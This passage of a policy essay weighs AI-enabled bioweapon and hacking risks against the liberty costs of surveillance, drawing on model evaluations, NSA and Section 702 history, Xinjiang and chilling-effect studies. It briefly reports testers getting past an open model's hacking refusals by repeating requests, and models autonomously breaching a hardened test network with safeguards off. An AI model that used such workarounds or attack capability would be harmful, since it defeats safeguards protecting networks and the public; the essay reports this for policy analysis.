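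With only nine successes, the trial cannot rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate. It is good evidence only that these models did not enable most beginners to make a virus. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody asked them to choose a dangerous pathogen or spread it. But five beginners succeeded within two months without any AI, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

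For newer models, the main evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, puts that model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

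In November the company also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from the company's exercise with teams of experts, some of whom worked on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's judgment but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

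Trained people may now be a bigger concern than beginners. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The wording is cautious, since research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose.

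### What AI adds to a hacker

The evidence on hacking is stronger. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

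AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test, in which models tried to break into a network. The network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

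The conditions favoured the attacker, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. Real targets can also be harder. In tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite". Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

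A flaw in software that everyone uses could turn an attack on one company into a global disaster. On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers. If a criminal with the same models had found the flaws first, he could have attacked a large part of the web before anyone else knew about them.

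### How far this is from civilizational devastation

None of this comes close to Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He describes even the attacks of 11 September 2001 as "insignificantly small-scale". They killed about 3,000 people, and his threshold is 400,000 times as many. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population, so an attacker using a pathogen would need one several times as deadly, or a series of successful attacks. Help with a known weapon could still lead to a horrifying number of deaths. But a model that helped to design a new pathogen would be more relevant to his hypothesis, and Anthropic says none of its released models can replace the experts needed for that.

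Hackers would probably have to reach the threshold through economic damage. World GDP is over $100 trillion a year, so losing half of it for a decade would cost more than $500 trillion. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, the Russian cyberattack of 2017, at about $10 billion. It would take more than 50,000 attacks of that size to do as much harm. Attacks on power and water supplies could also kill people, but engineers would be repairing the damage the whole time.

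AI does not yet seem to give one person the power to devastate civilization, and a government could not honestly tell its citizens that such a disaster was "reasonably certain or imminent", as Rawls's test requires. This may soon change. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Models first succeeded against the weak network only eight months before they succeeded repeatedly against the strong one.

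### Five things that a state could monitor

A state that wanted to prepare could monitor AI at several points, and most of them are far from people's homes.

| What the state monitors | AI danger it addresses | Whom it covers | Basic liberties at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Races and accidents, and some misuse | Chip makers, data-centre owners and their largest customers | None directly, unless inspectors can read customers' data |
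| Developers | Races, accidents and dangerous releases | Staff of the leading AI companies | Freedom of thought and speech, if research or publication needs permission |
| Conversations with hosted models | Misuse | Everyone who uses the models | Liberty of conscience, freedom of thought and speech |
| DNA synthesis orders | Biological misuse | Laboratories and other customers | Hardly any |
| Everyone | Misuse of any kind | The whole population | Most of Rawls's list |

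Chips are relatively easy to monitor because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised ones, few companies can make them, and the data centres that hold them can use as much electricity as a town. Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include owning a data centre or a factory.

The United States already controls some of these chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between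 its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

If they are right, a government can slow a developer considerably without watching any private citizen. But the rule restrains only one side, so it does not solve the problem Bostrom describes. American companies can still race one another, and China has a reason to build its own chips.

An international halt would restrain both sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them. The inspectors would need to know how much computing a customer did and roughly what kind, but would not need to read the customer's files.

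The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. A liberal should find this ban much harder to accept. Inspectors can count chips, but some AI research needs only a few people and a whiteboard, and to enforce the ban strictly, a government would have to know what those people were discussing.

Limits on computing would also become less effective over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years and only one or two in eight. Inspectors would have to visit ever smaller premises, and eventually homes. Chip monitoring can therefore delay the choice about ubiquitous surveillance for some years but may not remove it.

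### Watching the developers

Inspecting AI companies could help against both races and accidents. An inspector can check that a company ran the tests it promised and did not release a model that failed them, though she cannot find a danger that nobody has imagined.

Monitoring AI currently depends largely on the companies' cooperation. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, but did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with its own policies or judge whether the model was aligned.

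A later estimate shows how much can depend on the inspector's access. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had said that its own measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. METR's range includes values above and below a doubling, and Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but citizens cannot check the conclusion without the evidence. An inspectorate with legal powers could at least see it without the company's permission.

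As with virologists, the burden on liberty would be modest if the monitoring were confined to work. Developers' staff would need a protected way to report dangers to the inspectors, and heavy monitoring of their messages would discourage such reports.

### Filtering conversations and orders

Companies that run models on their own servers can check what users ask. When a question to Fable 5 triggers Anthropic's safeguards, a less capable model answers instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the company admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut its blocks on biology by about 85 per cent in August to reduce such mistakes, but still barred work, such as virology, that could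 also help someone make a weapon.

Whether such mistakes are tolerable depends on what happens after the filter stops a session. Suppose a service has 100 million sessions a week, 100 of them are dangerous, and its filter stops 5 per cent of all sessions, including every dangerous one. It would stop 5 million sessions, of which only one in 50,000 would be dangerous. Innocent users lose little if they merely get a weaker answer, but if an official reads each stopped conversation, millions of people lose their privacy every week, and reporting them to the police would be worse still.

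People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. A woman who has begun to doubt her religion may find it easier to ask a chatbot about it than to ask a priest. A filter that recognises only requests about pathogens and keeps no record would barely affect her. If the company stores every conversation and a government can search them, her liberty of conscience is in much more danger.

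Identity checks can reduce the need to monitor everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. As with a licence for explosives, the burden of being checked falls mainly on people who want the dangerous capability. However, the company decides who gets it, and a rejected scientist needs some way to appeal.

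Screening DNA orders remains useful however AI models change, because a person still needs physical material to make a virus. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to work out which materials to request. Those with AI made their first requests sooner but were no better at choosing the right materials. Screening is one of the few measures that work equally well against biologists whether or not they use AI, but it does nothing against hackers or accidents.

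Watching everyone would add the most if a person could do great harm with ordinary equipment and without a hosted model, a large data centre or a DNA company. For hacking, even the freedom tag might be less useful than it sounds, because as AI does more of the work, a state learns less by watching people and more by watching computers. A human hacker spends days typing, and the tag's camera can record every screen. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a few hours and no human help, so the camera might record only somebody typing one instruction.

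### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that no company can monitor. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warned that users could remove the safeguards and that developers could never recall a published model. They thought that some future models would therefore be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

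Later tests support the concern about safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Open models were also cheap. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

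In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stayed the same, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

This leaves little time for a measure that Bostrom considers promising. He observes that a dangerous technology may at first require special skill or equipment, so screening a small group of people could delay the danger for several years while others prepare. Identity checks for Mythos are a similar measure. But if an open model with the same abilities appears within months, people who failed the checks can download it.

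Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of the missing material. Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked first among open-weight models on a general index of ability on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A developer can therefore remove dangerous material and remain competitive, but the removal does not make a capable model safe.

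Open models also protect liberty. As AISI points out, people can run them privately, without sending data to the company that made them, and no provider can change or withdraw them. The woman with religious doubts could ask her questions without leaving a record on anyone else's server. A ban on all open models would push everyone towards services that a company, and perhaps a government, can monitor.

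A narrower rule would require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and would forbid publication only if the model gave serious help with weapons of mass destruction. Restricting what a few companies may publish is a real limit on expression, but a strict liberal can probably accept it for the same reason as a ban on publishing a pathogen's recipe. Allowing publication may be worse for liberty, because once a sufficiently dangerous model that runs on ordinary computers is public, the state can no longer prevent misuse by regulating the developer. Its remaining options are better defences, physical checks such as DNA screening, and watching the users.

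The rule would need China's support, since the leading open models come from there and a single country that allowed publication could defeat the rule everywhere. Theft could defeat it too, because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, and AI is making hacking easier. Somebody would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and companies that sell closed models would profit if most were judged too dangerous. A body independent of those companies should therefore run the tests and make the decisions, and it should publish its reasons wherever they would not help an attacker.

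## What surveillance programmes have caught and how their powers have been used

Watching the users of dangerous AI models is a reasonable option only if monitoring a whole population can find a few plotters whom nobody suspected, and if officials use their powers only for that purpose. Large surveillance programmes run over several decades provide evidence on both points, although governments did not use any of them to look for a person who wanted to end civilization.

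### A thousand false alarms per plotter

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, and that a detector catches 99.9 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would find 7,992 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thought a frightened public might accept a hundred innocent people for every plotter, even if everyone flagged were imprisoned. To reach that ratio, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

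These figures are for a single check, but a freedom tag would check people continuously. A detector that wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people each day would flag about 31 per cent of the world's population at least once over a year.

The workload would be manageable, since checking 8 million alerts a day at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 officers, far fewer than India alone employs. The main harm would be to the 8 million people a day whose private lives a stranger would look into.

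AI could spare most of the innocent people review by a stranger. Suppose an AI reviewer cleared 99 per cent of them and kept 99 per cent of the plotters flagged. That would leave 80,000 innocent people flagged, about ten per plotter. But the reviewer would also clear about 80 plotters by mistake, raising the total missed across both stages from 8 to 88, and in Bostrom's worst case a single miss is fatal.

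The calculation also assumes that the reviewer and the detector make different mistakes. An AI reviewer that watches the same recording may make the same ones, such as mistaking a home brewer's equipment for a laboratory. To do better, it would need new information, perhaps the brewer's purchases or messages, so the state would have to collect more about innocent people to clear them.

The detector's accuracy would also be hard to verify. False alarms are easy to measure because almost everyone is innocent, but measuring misses requires many real plotters. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses no more than one plotter in a thousand has to run it on about 3,000 real plotters without a miss. Far fewer people than that are known to have prepared to destroy civilization, so the designers would have to use actors or simulations, and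 real plotters might behave differently.

Watching fewer people improves the odds that a flagged person is a plotter, even with the same detector. Suppose 80 plotters need a type of equipment that only a million customers buy. The original detector would flag about 1,000 innocent customers, or about 13 per plotter.

| Group and method | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
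|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 0.1 per cent wrongly flagged | 7,992 of 8,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| Everyone, 0.01 per cent wrongly flagged | 7,992 of 8,000 | 800,000 | 100 |
| Everyone, 0.1 per cent wrongly flagged, then AI review | 7,912 of 8,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| A million buyers of special equipment, 0.1 per cent wrongly flagged | About 80 of 80 | 1,000 | 13 |

### Phone records and foreign targets

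The best-documented test of bulk collection is the NSA phone programme that Snowden revealed in 2013. The NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the programme with access to classified files.

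Before an analyst could search the phone records, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number it had been in contact with, every number those had been in contact with, and so on for three steps. If each phone had contact with 100 others, a single search could reach a million numbers.

PCLOB (2014) could not identify any case where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It had sometimes supplied extra leads about known suspects, though these mostly duplicated the FBI's own work, and had sometimes shown that a foreign plot had no American connection. The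 board advised the government to end the programme, though two of its five members dissented (Free Government Information).

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the narrower system that replaced it, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. The New York Times reported in 2020 that this system had cost about $100 million over four years and had produced unique information only twice. The NSA had already shut it down, and the legal authority for it lapsed that March.

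The programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did much better. It let agencies collect from American companies the calls and emails of chosen foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

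In a separate 2014 report on Section 702, PCLOB counted about 30 cases in which the programme had first revealed a terrorist or plot. In 2009, for example, the NSA was watching an email address that an al-Qaeda courier used in Pakistan when somebody in the United States wrote to it for advice on making explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway, and arrested him before he could attack.

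The board judged Section 702 valuable again in 2023, but it was less impressed by the FBI's searches for Americans. Americans who write to a foreign target end up in the database, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, quotes the board as writing in its 2023 report that the FBI had "struggled" to show the unique value of these searches in criminal investigations. A later staff report was more favourable. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the staff learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that agencies had stopped with the help of such searches.

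Section 702 covers far fewer people than the phone programme but has a better record, as one would expect from the base rates. Zazi was unknown, but he wrote to someone the NSA already had good reason to watch.

### From terrorists to plague-makers

Neither programme would be likely to find a student who makes a plague at home and tells nobody. Searches of the phone records began with a suspicious number, and a person who works alone may never call one. Section 702 could find him only if he wrote to a foreign target. A freedom tag would record what his hands were doing, so the phone programme's failure and Section 702's success are both weak evidence about whether the tag would work.

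A record without successes also doesn't prove that a programme is useless. If it had a fair chance to help in 50 investigations and never did, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. That rate might be too low to justify the programme against ordinary terrorism, but a 6 per cent chance of stopping a plague that would kill a billion people would save 60 million lives on average. Even so, 6 per cent is far below the interception rate that Bostrom's argument requires, so a state with such a programme would still need almost every other defence.

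Street cameras resemble the tag more closely, because they record behaviour. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras, compared with similar areas without them. The effect was clearest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. Much of the benefit probably came from deterrence, since a car thief who notices a camera can go elsewhere, and deterrence would not stop the apocalyptic residual.

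Evidence from existing street cameras gives little support to Bostrom's expectation that freedom tags would nearly eliminate many crimes. Tags might still cut crime much further than cameras do, because a tag follows its wearer everywhere.

### Searches outside the purpose

Evidence about misuse applies better to surveillance programmes aimed at catastrophic threats than evidence about success does, because an official's temptation to look up a critic has little to do with which weapon the system is supposed to find.

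PCLOB saw no evidence of bad faith in the phone programme and attributed the programme's breaches of the rules to its technical complexity and vast scope. But because American agencies had abused personal information in the twentieth century, PCLOB warned that officials might one day use the records for blackmail or intimidation.

Section 702 was more useful, but officials also misused it more. The 2023 report, as quoted by the Brennan Center, found tens of thousands of improper searches related to civil unrest between November 2020 and December 2021. The Brennan Center also lists baseless searches for protesters from across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to Lawfare, the secret court that supervises the programme found in 2022 that many of the FBI's "batch" searches, which look up many people at once for a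 single stated reason, had broken the rules.

The FBI blamed much of this on agents misunderstanding the rules. If so, it was not the deliberate seizure of power that Church and Snowden feared. But a donor still loses her privacy when an agent reads her messages without good reason, whatever the agent intended.

MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports that agencies complied with the targeting rules more than 99.8 per cent of the time. That figure covers only the choice of foreign targets, and an agency can choose them correctly and still misuse the messages it collects from them.

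The safeguards improved. The FBI stopped including Section 702 data in agents' searches by default and required agents to select it. Congress wrote stricter approval rules into law in 2024. Official figures in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* show that FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, still 94 per cent below the 2022 level.

Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that PCLOB's staff think this success may have a drawback, because agents may now hesitate to make searches that could reveal a threat. The managers of a programme that must not miss anyone would face constant pressure to relax such rules.

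A surveillance programme's purpose can also be widened lawfully. The 2024 law extended the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. ODNI reports that the court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025. Legislators had a serious reason for the change, because overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. They would have equally serious reasons to use a Panopticon against murder, child abuse and drunk driving.

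Singapore also widened the use of data collected in an emergency. In 2020 its government introduced TraceTogether to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19, and promised to use the data only for that. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. Public scrutiny partly worked, since the government had to explain itself and accept a limit, but most residents had already joined the system relying on a promise that turned out to be false.

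Australia kept closer to its promise. Its parliament made it a crime to use data from the COVIDSafe app for almost anything other than contact tracing, and the government shut the app down in 2022. By then the app had found only two cases that human tracers had missed. The American phone-records system that lapsed in 2020 had also produced very little. Governments may give up weak surveillance tools fairly easily, but these cases don't show that they would give up one that worked.

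### A law that expired while the collection continued

Section 702 is a better test because agencies value it highly. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702 information. Congress had always given the law an expiry date, and in 2026 it let the law expire.

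The 2024 renewal was for two years. In June 2026, after a short extension, the House and the Senate each failed in a series of votes to extend the law again and then left Washington, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR. Many members wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans. Democratic support also collapsed after President Donald Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Some legislators therefore refused to renew a surveillance power because they distrusted the person who would control it.

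The law lapsed on 12 June, but collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need an individual court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

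Six days before the lapse, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. If a president can replace an expired law with an executive order, the expiry date gives much less protection than it appears to.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the newly elected Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups opposed renewing it without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill.

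For a conditional liberal, this example is reasonably encouraging because the deadline forced a public argument and gave reformers bargaining power they would not have had over a permanent law. For Bostrom, it is a warning because a divided legislature let a power lapse while the danger it addressed remained. The nine months of continued collection reduce the risk that protection ends by accident, but they also allow an abusive programme to outlive the law that created it.

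### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a fragile safeguard. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, while the bulk phone programme was running in secret, and the board's first full-time chairman took office about a week before Snowden's documents appeared.

In January 2025 Trump began removing the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. James (2026) writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that Trump fired two of them without cause. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a district court ruled the firings unlawful and the government appealed. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. By April 2026 it had one member, Beth Williams.

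The favourable findings about Section 702 come from this period. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is a staff report that lists Williams as the only board member, and the Cato Institute argues that it is not a PCLOB report in any meaningful sense. Its statistics may well be right, since some match other official figures. But a report with only one board member could not have the authority of the 2014 report on phone records, which came from a bipartisan board whose dissenting members published their reasons.

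According to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The lawsuit over PCLOB was still pending in mid-November. If the ruling covers the board, a president who wanted to misuse a surveillance system could first dismiss the people appointed to oversee it.

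This weakens some of the designs that try to make a Panopticon safe by requiring several parties to approve its use. If one of those parties is an "independent" body that the president can replace, the president controls its approval too. In the United States, a court or Congress would be a better choice, because the president cannot dismiss judges or members of Congress.

### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

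In the western Chinese region of Xinjiang, the government has come closer than any of these programmes to preventive surveillance of a whole population. It began a campaign against terrorism there in 2014, after attackers killed dozens of people at a railway station in Kunming and a market in Urumqi. Police later adopted the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' home visits, and flags people for investigation.

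Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app for the mass surveillance system in Xinjiang, China, and reported in 2019 that the app directed officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or not socializing with neighbours. The main targets were Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Almost all people who do these things are innocent of terrorism.

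A leaked police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later that year, gives the results for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, which has roughly 10 million inhabitants. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

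Chinese officials said in December 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the surveillance software could recognize terrorists. A state that detains a very large share of a population will probably detain some future attackers even if it chooses people almost at random. The system may have prevented violence, but no liberal could accept its false-alarm rate or the way the state responded to alerts.

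Xinjiang supports the worry about a treaty that would require already repressive governments to build a Panopticon. It does not show more broadly that surveillance turns democracies into tyrannies, because China was a one-party state before it built its surveillance platform there.

Some of the same weaknesses appear in democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the Xinjiang platform with five other AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. The paper found three problems across different kinds of government: central databases that officials had repurposed for policing or political punishment, weak legal deterrents to misuse, and users who ignored the procedures for human oversight. These cases can show that requiring human oversight does little good if users ignore the procedures. Six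 systems cannot show how common such problems are, especially since the researchers chose systems that fitted a framework for studying authoritarian uses of AI.

### Whether people censor themselves

The Snowden leaks gave researchers an unusual chance to measure whether people who feel watched avoid lawful subjects, because millions learned about the NSA's programmes at almost the same time.

The legal scholar Jon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013. Views fell by about 20 per cent and had not recovered when his data ended 14 months later. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent.

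Neither study was a randomized experiment, so something else in the news could have contributed. The studies also measured curiosity about sensitive subjects and cannot show who stopped reading. But bomb-makers are far too rare to account for a 20 per cent fall, so almost all the people who stopped reading must have had a lawful interest in the news.

In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, and then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. Among people who thought such surveillance was justified, those who felt watched were less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. This is evidence against the view that surveillance silences only its opponents. But the participants were only saying how they would respond to an invented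 post, and they might act differently in real life.

Surveillance in East Germany was heavier and lasted longer. Andreas Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring districts where the Stasi had different numbers of informers. Decades later, people in the more heavily watched districts trusted others less and took less part in politics. The comparison is imperfect because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already discontented, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

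The freedom tag would probably have a larger effect than the NSA programmes, since the wearer could feel it around her neck. People might also get used to it, which would weaken the effect. These studies can't show which influence would be stronger, but they make it hard to believe that monitoring has no effect on people who have done nothing wrong.

### When an AI company refuses

If AI does most of the monitoring in a surveillance system, the company that supplies the AI may be one of the few parties still able to refuse an order. In 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The department wanted permission for every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

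"Every lawful use" includes a good deal of surveillance under American law. For example, the government can buy people's personal data from commercial brokers, a practice privacy groups want Congress to stop. A human analyst could read only a little of that data, but an AI model could combine it into a profile of almost anybody. A legal and fairly limited practice could therefore become ubiquitous surveillance without any change in the law.

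The department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the government ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with it. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that she called the label unlawful retaliation. Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

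A second court ruled against Anthropic, which had won in the first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported on 25 September that the federal appeals court in Washington had found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering what to do next.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have been a limited safeguard, because the government could still buy a model from a company with fewer objections. Refusal works only if every capable supplier refuses, and no supplier could withhold an open model that the government had already downloaded. Another objection to relying on companies is that voters did not choose Anthropic's executives. A law against mass surveillance by AI would bind every supplier and department, and citizens could change it.

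### When an AI company reports its users

Companies can also give the state too little help. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that in June 2025 OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not report it, because the conversations did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

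After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now report such an account. The change is understandable, because under the old standard, which resembles Rawls's public-order test, the company gave the police no warning eight months before the murders.

A looser standard brings back the problem of false alarms. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and ten of the users later kill someone. If it reports every account, the police receive 10,000 names for each killer. If it reports only the 1,000 most alarming accounts, and these include five of the killers, the police receive 200 names for each killer, but the other five killers go unreported. Many of the other people reported would be novelists, players of violent games, or people in distress who might stop asking for help if they expected a police visit.

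More information might not have been enough in Tumbler Ridge. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns and later returned them. A report from OpenAI could have led them to act differently, but they would still have had to decide what to do about someone who had not yet committed a crime.

Reporting is easier to justify for biological weapons than for violent talk. Millions of people write angrily or imaginatively about guns, but very few have an innocent reason to ask for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Those who do are mostly scientists, and a company could identify them in advance. A rule that covered only such requests would produce fewer false alarms and reveal less about users' beliefs and private troubles.

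The company would still have to keep some conversations and let an employee read them. It could limit this by deleting everything its filter doesn't flag and requiring a warrant before it hands over anything beyond the flagged messages. Storing every conversation in case one later proved important would create the kind of searchable archive Snowden warned about.
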